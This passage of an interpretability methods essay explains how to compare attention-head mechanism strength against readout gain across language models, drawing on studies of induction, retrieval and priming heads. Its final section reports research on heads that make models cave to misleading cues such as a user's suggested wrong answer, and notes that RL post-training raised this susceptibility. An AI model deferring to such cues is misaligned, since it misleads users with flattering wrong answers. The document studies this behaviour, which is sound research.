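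A strength measure that includes the readout can't be used to isolate the readout. In the first numerical example, A had a readout gain of 2 and B a gain of 3, and all of the behaviour came from the mechanism. The ablation effect equals gS, so if a researcher matches the models at an ablation effect of 1.2, the strength must be 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Both models then show 1.2 of the behaviour, so their readouts look identical even though B's gain is 1.5 times A's.

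Matching on the direct contribution is less damaging because it hides only differences in the output head. Differences in how the later layers respond can still show up, so this measure is better for studying those layers than for studying the readout as a whole.

No single measure of strength is free of problems. The size of the vector o reflects both attention and writing and excludes the readout, but it has no common unit across two separately trained models, since a vector of length 5 may be large in one residual stream and small in another. Applying the unembedding to o gives a common unit, logits, but the measure then includes the output head. Attention weights already share a scale from 0 to 1, but they leave out what the head writes, and weights recorded while a model is answering can partly reflect the answer it has chosen.

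### Putting two models on the same scale

The same formula can give scores on different scales because researchers apply it to different inputs. Aoyama and colleagues repeat 50 random tokens, or fewer if the model's context is short. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) also repeats 50 but puts a start token first, while *The Readout Shortcut* draws its tokens only from digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. Yin and Steinhardt divide by the head's total attention. These choices affect the score because a head's attention weights at each position sum to 1. A longer sequence has more positions that can share this total, and a start token can take a large share of it, since many models concentrate attention on the first token.

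Tokenisation causes a similar problem, because the same text can be 1,000 tokens long in one model and 1,200 in another. Random tokens also come from different vocabularies, so the test sequences may be rarer or stranger for one model. Using random tokens at all may be less of a problem, since *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found similar distributions of prefix-matching scores on random and well-formed sequences, though this is only weak evidence that the heads do the same thing in both cases.

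In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four model families the same test, a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. They also measured a behaviour that induction heads should support. They prompted each model with a list of 500 words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability it gave to the word that had followed that one in the list. The probabilities below are averages over 5,000 shuffled lists. Those for the instruct models are from runs with one random head ablated.

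| Model | Mean induction score, base | Mean induction score, instruct | Probability of next word, base | Probability of next word, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.0437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.0017 | 0.0054 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.0713 | 0.0050 |

The scores do not match the behaviour. Of the base models, Mistral has the highest score and the lowest probability. Post-training slightly lowers Mistral's score but raises its probability about seventyfold. In Gemma, the score rises slightly and the probability falls by more than 90%. If the scores measured strength, these mismatches would be large readout effects.

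The scores are weak evidence for that reading because they are averages over all the heads in a model, most of which are not induction heads. A change in the few that matter would hardly move the average. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reached a prefix-matching score of 0.3. Llama-3.1-8B has an average above 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two studies probably computed different quantities, even though both describe a standard induction score.

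The behaviour also depends heavily on the prompt. When Bajaj and colleagues showed the models examples of lists being copied in order, the two Llama models assigned probabilities of 1.00 and 0.98 to the correct next item. Llama can therefore do the task, and its low figure in the table reflects how it responds to an unexplained list of words. Researchers should measure strength on the prompts that produce the behaviour as well as on any synthetic test.

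### One head, ten heads or all of them

A score for a whole model has to combine the scores of its heads. Reporting only the best head's score is simple but unstable. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, some heads had much lower induction scores in one version of Pythia 160M than in another, while others had higher scores. In such a case, the best head could weaken even if the model as a whole did not.

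The number of heads above a cut-off can be a poor measure of how well a model copies, because a few strong heads may outperform many moderate ones and copying may not go through these heads at all. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have a separate copying component. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3, while the models with the copying component had only four but copied better.

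A fixed number of top heads is a larger fraction of the heads in a small model than in a large one. In Yin and Steinhardt's study, ten heads are 21% of the heads in the smallest Pythia model and 1% of those in the largest. They used the top 2% instead, which is one head in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest. This is fairer, but it assumes that the mechanism occupies the same proportion of heads in every model.

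*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how this shifted the second. To find the heads that carry this effect, he ranked them on half of the topics. He then patched the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" run into the "No" run on the other half, and measured the share of the shift that this reproduced, where 1 is the whole shift.

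| Models | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Three base models, 4B to 7.6B parameters | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Three smallest instruct models, 0.5B to 1.5B | 1.06 to 1.44 |
| Instruct models, 7B to 9B | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Instruct models, 70B to 72B | 0.28 to 0.40 |

Ten random heads carried a share of at most 0.10. Shares can exceed 1 because other heads push the answer the opposite way. The share also fell between each base model and its instruct version, from 1.24 to 0.52 in Mistral-7B and from 1.06 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models in each pair have the same number of heads, so size does not fully explain the differences in share. A later instruct release of Qwen3-4B was an exception, at 1.24.

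A top-ten score will therefore understate the mechanism's strength in larger models, and often in instruct models too. Suppose the ten strongest heads have a combined strength of 0.8 in both a small model and a large one, but account for the whole effect in the small model and 35% of it in the large one. If every unit of strength has the same effect within a model, the whole mechanism has a strength of 0.8 in the small model and about 2.3 in the large one. The readout gain cancels because the share is a ratio of two effects in the same model, gS_10/gS_all. Self-repair and opposing heads can distort the result, so this is a rough correction at best.

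### Detector coverage

Coverage is the fraction of a mechanism's heads that a measurement or intervention includes. Bayram (2026) encountered the problem of coverage in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, a study of rotary position encoding, which represents a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the vectors that determine attention. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and the slow ones can distinguish positions that are far apart. Bayram asked whether a setting that slows the rotation prevents retrieval heads from forming, and which of the rotating dimensions those heads need.

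He hid a random five-character passphrase in text from old books and asked the model to repeat it. To give every model the same test, he wrote each sample as plain text and kept only those whose length in tokens suited all the models. He counted a head as a retrieval head if, at the point where the answer begins, its strongest attention fell on the passphrase sentence in more than 10% of samples on average. This gave 42 retrieval heads in LLaMA-2-7B, 47 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B. The model with the fastest rotation had the fewest, so slower rotation evidently did not prevent retrieval heads, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rotation speed.

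The first problem was comparing the size of the causal effects. Bayram set the 16 slowest of 128 dimensions to zero in each model's top 30 retrieval heads. Recall of the passphrase fell from 1.00 to 0.885 in OLMo and to 0.31 in Qwen, a drop six times as large. But the 30 heads were about 36% of the retrieval heads detected in OLMo and about half of those in Qwen. Removing all the detected heads reversed the ranking: recall fell to zero in OLMo but only to 0.58 in Qwen.

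Varying the coverage within each model confirmed that an intervention's effect depends heavily on how many heads it covers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the same kind of intervention lowered recall by 0.045 when it covered 30% of the detected heads, by 0.585 at 50% and by 0.975 at 100%. In Mistral-7B, the drop was 0.005 at 31%, 0.225 at 62% and 0.69 at 100%. A researcher who patched only 30 heads in Mistral would have concluded that its recall does not depend on these dimensions.

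Equalising coverage at half of the detected heads still left large differences, with drops of 0.125 in OLMo, 0.14 in Mistral, 0.195 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.585 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. These results depended on the detector. Bayram also tried a stricter detector, which scores a head's attention to the passphrase as the model produces each token of the answer. It selected largely different heads. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.14 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.36 in Mistral.

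| Model | Drop in recall, original detector | Drop in recall, stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.925 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.205 | 1.0 |

The difference between the two models disappeared. The original detector had apparently located the relevant heads poorly in Mistral, so half of the heads it listed did not make up half of the mechanism. Bayram therefore claims only that the effect has the same direction in all five models and does not compare its size. That caution is justified, and the stricter detector doesn't establish that the effects are equal either. Recall can't fall below zero, so two models that both collapse completely may still differ in how easily they collapse. Most of these runs also used a single random seed, and the original detector gave a drop of 0.72 in one Qwen run and 0.925 in another at the same nominal coverage.

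### A procedure

The following procedure guards against most of these errors.

1. **Write shared prompts.** Write them as plain text and keep those that suit both tokenisers and context lengths. Include prompts that produce the behaviour under study, and treat start tokens and normalisation the same way in both models.
2. **Select and measure on different prompts.** Choose the heads on one half and measure them on the other. The highest scores in any set are partly luck, and a model with more heads gives luck more chances. Selection was stable in GPT-2 small, where the ranking of heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, but this needs checking in each model.
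3. **Use two measures of different kinds.** An attention score and a direct contribution are a reasonable pair, because the first contains none of the readout and the second includes what the head writes. If they disagree about which model is stronger, report both and do not claim a single difference in strength.
4. **Keep ablation separate.** Use it to confirm that the heads matter in each model, with the head removed before the output projection and the result measured in log-probabilities. In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 99.5% on copying and zero on arithmetic, which left little room to see a moderate change on the first task and none to see further damage on the second.
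5. **Check coverage.** Ablate or patch a growing share of the ranked heads in each model until the effect levels off, and compare the result with that of random heads. Then repeat this with a second detector. If the effect is still growing at the end of the list, or the second detector finds important heads that the first one missed, the measured strength is too low by an unknown amount.

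## Matching by selecting comparable models, checkpoints and prompts

The simplest way to equalise mechanism strength is to select models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) or prompts for which it is already equal. The researcher doesn't alter either model, so every strength in the comparison is one that occurs without intervention. However, the selected cases may differ in other ways that also affect behaviour.

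### Pairing models and checkpoints

Suppose model A has stronger induction heads than model B at the end of training. A's heads were weaker earlier in training, so an earlier checkpoint of A may match the finished B. The steps are:

1. Measure strength at many checkpoints of both models, on the same prompts.
2. Find the range of strengths that both models reach, and drop the checkpoints outside it.
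3. Pair each remaining checkpoint of B with the checkpoint of A closest to it in strength, with a limit on the gap that is set in advance.
4. Compare behaviour within the pairs at several strengths, and repeat this with other training runs.

If the ranges of mechanism strength don't overlap, no pairs can be matched on strength. Any estimate at equal strength then depends on extending a curve beyond the data, which can make a readout effect appear where none exists.

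Trott's measurements of attention to the previous token illustrate such a pool. They cover 576 model states, with 16 checkpoints for each run. The attention appears at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models it starts earlier, rises faster and peaks higher, so the ranges overlap only up to the smaller model's peak. Matching a small model at that peak may require a checkpoint of the larger model from when its head is still forming. The larger model may then have seen only a few billion tokens, while a fully trained small model has seen about 300 billion, and their behaviour will differ for many reasons besides the readout. Close matches would also be scarce, because only four of the 16 checkpoints in each run come after step 1,000.

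Pairing runs of the same size at the same step avoids these differences, because such runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. But Trott found that runs of the same size follow almost the same trajectory, with an average correlation of 0.99, so they probably offer only a narrow range of strengths. They are more useful for repeating a comparison than for closing a large gap in strength.

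### Equal compute and unequal strength

Training two models with the same amount of computation doesn't give them equally strong mechanisms. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of three sizes, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with copying exercises. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. The exercises became rarer during training and had disappeared by the end. Models of the same size had the same number of training steps.

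Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and tested the models on 19 small tasks, giving ten examples of each task in the prompt. The table gives the relative change in the average score for two of the four kinds of training.

| Parameters | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | Natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% |
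| 0.13 billion | With forward copying | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | With forward copying | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With forward copying | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text models lost the most at every size. At the two smaller sizes, the copying exercises had produced induction heads in earlier layers and in slightly more places, so stronger signs of the mechanism did not mean that a model relied on those heads more. The two did coincide in the largest models, where the natural-text model had higher early peaks in induction score and 12 selected heads with a positive score, compared with six in the model trained with forward copying.

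The evidence for the smaller models is also weaker than it looks, because removing random heads changed the score by up to 17%. If we subtract the random-head change at 0.5 billion parameters, the natural-text model no longer loses more than the model trained with forward copying (10.4 versus 14.1 percentage points).

Another difficulty is that the ablation may remove a smaller share of the mechanism in some models than in others. Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in each layer, which is a single head in layers of 12 to 24 heads. If the copying exercises spread induction over several heads in a layer, removing one leaves more of the mechanism in place. This agrees with Sabry and Belz's explanation that the exercises created redundant heads, but a model can depend less on each head and still depend just as much on induction.

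The models also differed in general quality. The natural-text models were better at predicting unseen text at every size. Their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 21.8 at the smallest size and 14.1 at the largest, compared with 25.8 and 14.9 for the forward-copying models. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that some of the differences may arise because the exercises displaced natural text.

### Leaving out models that lack the mechanism

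A model that never developed the mechanism can't provide evidence about how models use it. To exclude such models, the researcher chooses a test of the mechanism that is separate from the behaviour under study, sets a cut-off, and applies it before looking at the behavioural results. The report should still include the number of excluded models and their results.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) followed a similar procedure with small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each document gives an item a value, repeats it several times, and later gives the item a new value once. The model must then state the current value. The right answer is always both the most recent value and the rarest, so a model can follow either rule and make no mistakes. To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited the documents so that the old value appeared once and the new one, still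 the right answer, appeared several times. If the edit makes the model favour the old value more, the model prefers rare values; if less, repetition is helping the new value.

Some models never learned to look up the item and instead copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. This gave the right answer about a third of the time when the answer could be at any of three distances. Liao and Liang detected retrieval by testing whether a model could predict repeated values earlier in the document, which the fixed-distance rule can't do. They counted the retrieval circuit as formed if accuracy was above 0.95 on this test and above 0.99 on the final question.

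The circuit failed to form in four of the five settings with the least repetition, and Liao and Liang left all five out of the main analysis. Three of the four models without the circuit had settled on the fixed-distance rule. Results from these models cannot show how a retrieval circuit chooses between values. However, the edit favoured the new value in at least 95% of their documents, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that models prefer the value they have seen most often. Earlier studies of conflicting information in prompts had reported such a preference. The same misleading result appeared temporarily in models that did form the circuit. At the last test before it formed, 32 of the 75 runs in the main analysis favoured the new value in more than 80% of documents.

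The exclusion was easy because every run ended training with an accuracy of either at most 0.046 or at least 0.999 on the retrieval test, so almost any cut-off would have excluded the same models. With graded induction scores, a cut-off would still leave large differences in strength among the models that pass.

Even in this clean case, exclusion wasn't enough. In one run, the circuit had formed by step 5,000, but the edit still favoured the new value in most documents until at least step 10,000. By step 12,000 the result had reversed. Accuracy on the final question was perfect throughout. The circuit's age may matter as well as its presence. It formed before step 1,000 in some settings and near step 6,000 in others, so models at the same training step can have circuits of very different ages.

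The random seed mattered even more. In one setting, three runs that differed only in their seed favoured the old value in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. All three had the circuit and near-perfect accuracy. A comparison based on one run per setting could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the seed, and testing more documents would not have revealed the problem. Matched comparisons therefore need several training runs on each side.

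### Different numbers of relevant heads

Removing a mechanism is a different intervention in a model with one relevant head than in a model with three. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, which studied 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. The training strings fit two rules. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also requires correct nesting. Models with heads whose attention tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule on new strings.

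To test whether the heads caused this, Li and colleagues made every head in every model attend equally to all earlier tokens. They did not ablate only the relevant heads because the number of these heads varied between models, and some had none, which would have put the models on an "unequal footing". The intervention lowered accuracy under the nesting rule in models with one type of relevant head, but raised it in models with another type. Models with the second type followed the rule more even though those heads worked against it, so a mechanism can have a negative readout gain even when its presence predicts more of the behaviour. Ablating one head at a time gave the same trend but weaker effects.

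In the line Y = a + gS, flattening all attention patterns makes S zero in every model. This matches the models on strength, but the gain g then has no effect on behaviour, so we can't learn anything about it from the remaining difference. The intervention also removes every other attention pattern and whatever those patterns contributed.

Models with and without the relevant heads also differed in depth and in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. A classifier given only depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted the rule with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.85 for a classifier based on the relevant heads. Li and colleagues therefore compared models with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group with mixed behaviour, the median model without the heads was at or below the bottom quarter of the models with them, so the heads provide information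 beyond these settings.

For a second task, turning English statements into questions, they used 79 models that differed essentially only in their seed. Fifty-nine had a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb, and these models formed questions by the grammatical rule more often than the others. But ablating the heads changed this behaviour by less than one percentage point on average. A head's presence can therefore correlate with a behaviour that doesn't depend on it, even among models with the same size, data and training stage.

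### Comparing prompts of equal strength

A mechanism's strength also varies from prompt to prompt within a model, so two models with unequal average strength may have equal strength on some prompts. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records the strength on each, at the position where the behaviour is measured. The researcher then keeps the prompts on which the two strengths are nearly equal, sorts them into bands from weak to strong, and compares behaviour within each band. Using the same prompts for both models removes differences in wording and difficulty. If too few prompts qualify, the researcher can compare the models on different prompts where the mechanism is equally strong, but then has to check that those prompts are similar in length, word frequency and difficulty.

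Ren and Wang's study of repetition priming shows why this is necessary. Priming is the increase in a model's margin for the right answer when a word is repeated. To measure retrieval, they added up the attention from the last token to earlier occurrences of the word, averaged this over the heads in each layer, and divided it by the amount that uniform attention would give. Most models of both types, base and instruct, attended to earlier occurrences more than uniform attention would. In the base models, more attention correlated with more priming. In the instruct models, the correlations were all below 0.12 in absolute value and not significant. Ren and Wang infer that both types retrieve the earlier occurrence but differ in the readout, where later processing in instruct models stops it from determining the answer.

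The claim requires equal retrieval strength, but the attention data suggest that it differed. Attention to earlier occurrences was consistently high in the base models but varied more among the instruct models. In the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, it fell with each increase in size, and the largest model attended to earlier occurrences less than it would have with uniform attention. Ren and Wang suggest that post-training may begin to suppress retrieval at that scale. The next table shows priming at the final exposure in this family, for sorting words as living or nonliving and for a second task, sentence completion.

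| Parameters | Sorting, base | Sorting, instruct | Completion, base | Completion, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.18 | 3.78 | 2.11 | 1.78 |
| 3 billion | 5.59 | 3.31 | 2.42 | 1.32 |
| 7 billion | 5.52 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 1.14 |
| 14 billion | 5.32 | −4.14 | 2.95 | 0.61 |

Priming in the instruct models falls as attention falls, as we would expect if weaker retrieval were the cause. In the completion task, all eight instruct models showed positive priming, so a weaker mechanism could in principle explain the whole gap. A weaker mechanism alone can't explain the −4.14 in the sorting task, because even losing a helpful mechanism completely would not make repetition harmful.

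The weak correlations don't show a lower readout gain either. If behaviour follows a straight line plus unrelated variation, the correlation between strength and behaviour is

r = gσ_S / √(g²σ_S² + σ_e²)

where σ_S is the spread of strength across trials and σ_e is the spread of everything else. Take two models with a gain of 2 and σ_e = 1. If σ_S is 0.5 in one and 0.05 in the other, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.10, although the readouts are identical. The slope of behaviour against strength is a better measure of gain, but Ren and Wang report correlations.

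The attention measure may also cover the wrong positions. It includes only those of the repeated word, but a model could copy the earlier answer by attending to the answer itself. Replacing the earlier answers with dots left the base models with only about 15% of their priming, so most of it depended on those answers.

For the ablation, they ranked the heads in each model by how well attention to earlier occurrences predicted priming, and removed the top ten. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62. In the instruct version, priming went from 2.05 to 1.97, close to the 2.01 after removing random heads. But attention barely predicts priming in the instruct models, so the top ten heads there may have ranked highest mostly by chance, and the ablation may have missed the heads that do the retrieval.

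In another test, Ren and Wang reversed the meaning of the answer labels halfway through. Three of the seven base models still showed a significant benefit for words they had seen before, and none of the instruct models did. But base models had more priming to begin with, so any that remains is easier to detect. The benefit was 1.00 in base Llama 3. If it shrank in proportion to priming, it would be about 0.30 in the instruct version. With 20 words per group and the same spread as the base model, the standard error would be about 0.4, so the test would probably not detect it.

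None of this shows that the readouts are the same. A matched analysis could answer more of the question. The existing design suits it because 182 words, four lags (the number of other words between repetitions) and three repeated exposures give 2,184 repeated trials per model. The analysis would need to do the following.

1. **Choose heads without using priming.** Select them in the base model by their attention to earlier words and answers, on half of the words. Use the same heads in its instruct version, and search there for any new ones.
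2. **Measure strength on every trial.** Record these heads' attention and their direct contribution to the answer on the other half of the words.
3. **Match within pairs.** Compare the base and instruct versions of one model on the same word, lag and exposure, keep the trials with nearly equal strength, and report how many remain. The prompt format should also be the same, since only the instruct models received a chat template.
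4. **Compare at two or more strengths.** A gap at a single strength could come from the constant a instead of the gain.

If the instruct model still shows less priming on the matched trials, weaker retrieval on the chosen measures can't be the reason. Some model pairs may have no matched trials, which is most likely for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In that case, selecting prompts can't separate strength from readout.

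### Errors that selection creates

Matching on a noisy score leaves part of the original difference in place. Suppose prompts in model A have an average strength of 0.8 and prompts in model B an average of 0.4. In both models, the true strength varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. A researcher keeps the prompts that score 0.6 in each model. For A this is an unusually low score, and for B an unusually high one, so in both cases part of the deviation is likely to be error. If strengths and errors follow bell curves, the expected true strength for a score x is

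E[S | x] = μ + ρ(x − μ)

where μ is the model's average and ρ, the reliability of the score, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in strength. Here ρ is 0.5, so the selected prompts have an average true strength of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B. With a readout gain of 2 in both models, A will show 0.4 more of the behaviour, and the researcher will report a readout effect that doesn't exist. This is regression to the mean. In general, a share 1 − ρ of the original gap in strength survives the match.

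The researcher can detect the problem by measuring the selected prompts a second time, independently, because A's average rises towards 0.7 and B's falls towards 0.5. Averaging four independent measurements before selecting raises the reliability to 0.8 and reduces the false effect to 0.16. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't help, since a model's attention to a fixed prompt is normally the same each time. The error comes from the gap between the score and the operation it is meant to measure, so the repeated measurements should use reworded prompts or a different kind of score. The researcher can also match on the estimate μ + ρ(x − μ) instead of the raw score.

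Selecting on behaviour causes a different error. For example, four models might cover every combination of a strength of 0.4 or 0.8 with a gain of 1.5 or 3, so that strength and gain are unrelated. Their behaviour, gS, is 0.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. If a researcher matches them on capability by keeping only the two that score 1.2, the model with the stronger mechanism has the lower gain. The selection produces this pattern, which could be mistaken for evidence that models compensate for weak mechanisms with sensitive readouts. Keeping every model that scores at least 1.2 produces a weaker version of the same pattern.

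Selection on behaviour can be hard to notice. Researchers select on behaviour when they require high accuracy, but also when they exclude models in which ablation has little effect, because that effect also depends on both strength and gain. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem in cancer genetics. Editing genes with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and researchers using the method unintentionally selected cells with a defective p53 response. Liao and Liang's retrieval test also measures behaviour, but its scores are so close to zero or one that it mainly separates models that have the circuit from models that don't. When scores are graded, researchers should select on a measure taken before the readout, such as attention, and check whether the conclusion changes when they put the excluded models back.

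## Setting one model's mechanism to the other's strength

Selecting cases where the mechanism is equally strong in both models fails when the two models have no mechanism strengths in common. The researcher can then intervene on one model, the recipient, and scale its mechanism until it is as strong as in the other model, the donor. The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the prompts into a calibration half and a test half that share no questions.
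2. Measure the mechanism's strength in both models on the calibration half.
3. Scale the recipient's mechanism by several factors and keep the factor that brings its strength closest to the donor's, without looking at behaviour.
4. On the test half, check that the strengths still match and measure behaviour.
5. Exchange the roles of donor and recipient and repeat.

Step 3 has to ignore behaviour because some factor will often make the two models behave alike, whatever the cause of the difference.

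For an attention head, the usual method is to multiply the attention to the relevant tokens by a factor λ before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the head gave those tokens a total weight of w, it now gives them

w′ = λw / (1 − w + λw)

Doubling λ therefore doesn't double the attention. A weight of 0.2 becomes 0.33 with λ = 2 and 0.5 with λ = 4. To reach a target weight w*, the researcher needs

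λ = w*(1 − w) / (w(1 − w*))

which is 2.67 for a move from 0.2 to 0.4. This holds for one head at one position. If the intervention covers many heads, or if the strength measure comes from a later layer, the researcher has to try a range of factors. No factor can help if the recipient lacks the mechanism, because any multiple of zero is zero.

### The fraction of the difference that moves

Let Y_R and Y_D be the natural behaviour of the recipient and the donor, and Y_R′ the recipient's behaviour after scaling. The fraction of the behavioural difference that the intervention moves is

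M = (Y_R′ − Y_R) / (Y_D − Y_R)

The share of the difference that remains at equal strength is 1 − M. If M is near 1, unequal strength is enough to explain the difference. If M is near 0, either strength isn't the reason or the intervention missed the mechanism. An M above 1 suggests another difference between the models was partly offsetting the effect of strength, although it can also mean the scaling went too far. A negative M means the recipient moved away from the donor.

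In the first numerical example, A had a strength of 0.8 and a gain of 2, and B had a strength of 0.4 and a gain of 3. Raising B's strength to A's takes B's behaviour from 1.2 to 2.4, while A's is 1.6, so M is 3. Lowering A's strength to B's takes A's behaviour from 1.6 to 0.8, so M is 2. Both values exceed 1 because B's higher gain offsets most of the effect of its weaker mechanism. If behaviour is linear in strength in each model, the ratio of M with B as the recipient to M with A as the recipient equals g_B/g_A, which is 1.5 here.

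M is unreliable when the models behave almost alike. The natural difference in this example is 0.4, so an error of 0.2 in the scaled behaviour changes M by 0.5.

### Heads that respond to misleading cues

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin applied this method to successive training stages. They studied multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong option. The cues included a user's suggestion of that option, such as "the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and chooses the cued option with it. Susceptibility is how much the cue raises the probability of that option, so it also reflects shifts too small to change the answer.

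To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue. Replacing the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The four types of cue acted largely through the same heads. In two of the models, replacing heads chosen without using one type of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that type had changed. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where replacing the top eight reversed only 44%.

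They call a head a reader if its strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the cued option, and a writer if it has a large effect but usually attends elsewhere. They measured strength by the reader attention rate, the share of questions on which a reader's strongest attention falls on the cued letter. This measure is flawed because most readers changed few answers when patched alone, and because the rate partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Even with no cue in the prompt, the readers' rate was 0.22 to 0.47 on questions where the model chose the letter that would have been cued, and 0.04 where it answered correctly.

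### A difference in strength caused by the prompt format

Base models read plain text, while post-trained models expect a chat template that marks the turns of a conversation. Gupta and colleagues compared both kinds of model in both formats, using only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which each model caved to the cue.

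| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, post-trained | Chat, base | Chat, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

In chat format, post-training seems to make four of the six models cave more. In plain text, the increase disappears or reverses in all of those four except OLMo-2, and OLMo-2's increase is not significant when caving is measured from generated answers instead of option-letter scores.

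The chat comparison is misleading partly because four of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so there were few questions on which they could cave. The mechanism was also nearly inactive in chat format. On a separate set of questions, the base Llama's reader attention rate was 0.40 in plain text and 0.00 in chat format. A researcher who tested only in chat format would find a large behavioural difference between the base and post-trained models and could easily attribute it to the readout.

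Little training is needed to make the mechanism active in chat format. Fine-tuning the base Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues raised caving to between 0.86 and 0.94 on a fixed set of questions, compared with 0.80 for a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the resulting changes in answers. Without any training, adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised susceptibility from 0.06 to 0.14, but it was only 0.04 when the same text had no chat roles. Adding the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations as a single vector at an early layer raised caving from 0.18 to 0.87, while a random vector of similar size left it near the base level.

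Gupta and colleagues also tested whether post-training had changed the heads' own weights. They copied the base model's query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, and output weights for three readers and three writers into the fine-tuned model. Caving went from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82, so the difference between the models doesn't lie in those weights. This swap doesn't match strength, because a copied head still takes its input from the recipient's other layers and can be as strong or as weak as the head it replaced. Copying the fine-tuned model's first 12 layers into the base model raised caving from 0.21 to 0.90, but exchanging whole stacks of layers is a much broader intervention. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, and *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) use such exchanges to locate changes by depth.

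### Swapping attention patterns between training stages

The study's closest match is between two checkpoints of one model. Tulu-3-8B, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, and OLMo-2-7B both have public checkpoints from after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards answers that a program can check. Across several model sizes and sets of cues, susceptibility rose from the DPO to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those rises were significant after correction for multiple testing. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where RL had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Confidence on questions without a cue did not change reliably, so lower confidence probably doesn't explain the rise.

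To test whether attention explains the rise, Gupta and colleagues ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt. This is close to a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which one run's patterns are imposed on another. The swap covered all heads and positions in the six layers just below the lowest reader (layers 10 to 15 in Tulu and 12 to 17 in OLMo). The recipient checkpoint computed everything else with its own weights, and there was no factor to choose.

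| Recipient | M in Tulu | M in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| RL checkpoint | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DPO checkpoint | 0.73 | 0.62 |

All the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, and the models still correctly answered the questions that had no cues. M is almost the same in both directions. If the relationship were linear, this would mean that the two checkpoints have nearly equal gains, which is plausible for checkpoints so close together in training. The remaining 27% to 39% must come from something other than the attention patterns in these six layers.

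Gupta and colleagues also compared the swap with swaps in other layers, since any disturbance might change susceptibility. They had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping the strongest control set without middle or reader layers. Tulu did not meet this criterion. Swapping two random sets that included layer 17, which holds the main writer, moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, about as much as swapping the middle layers.

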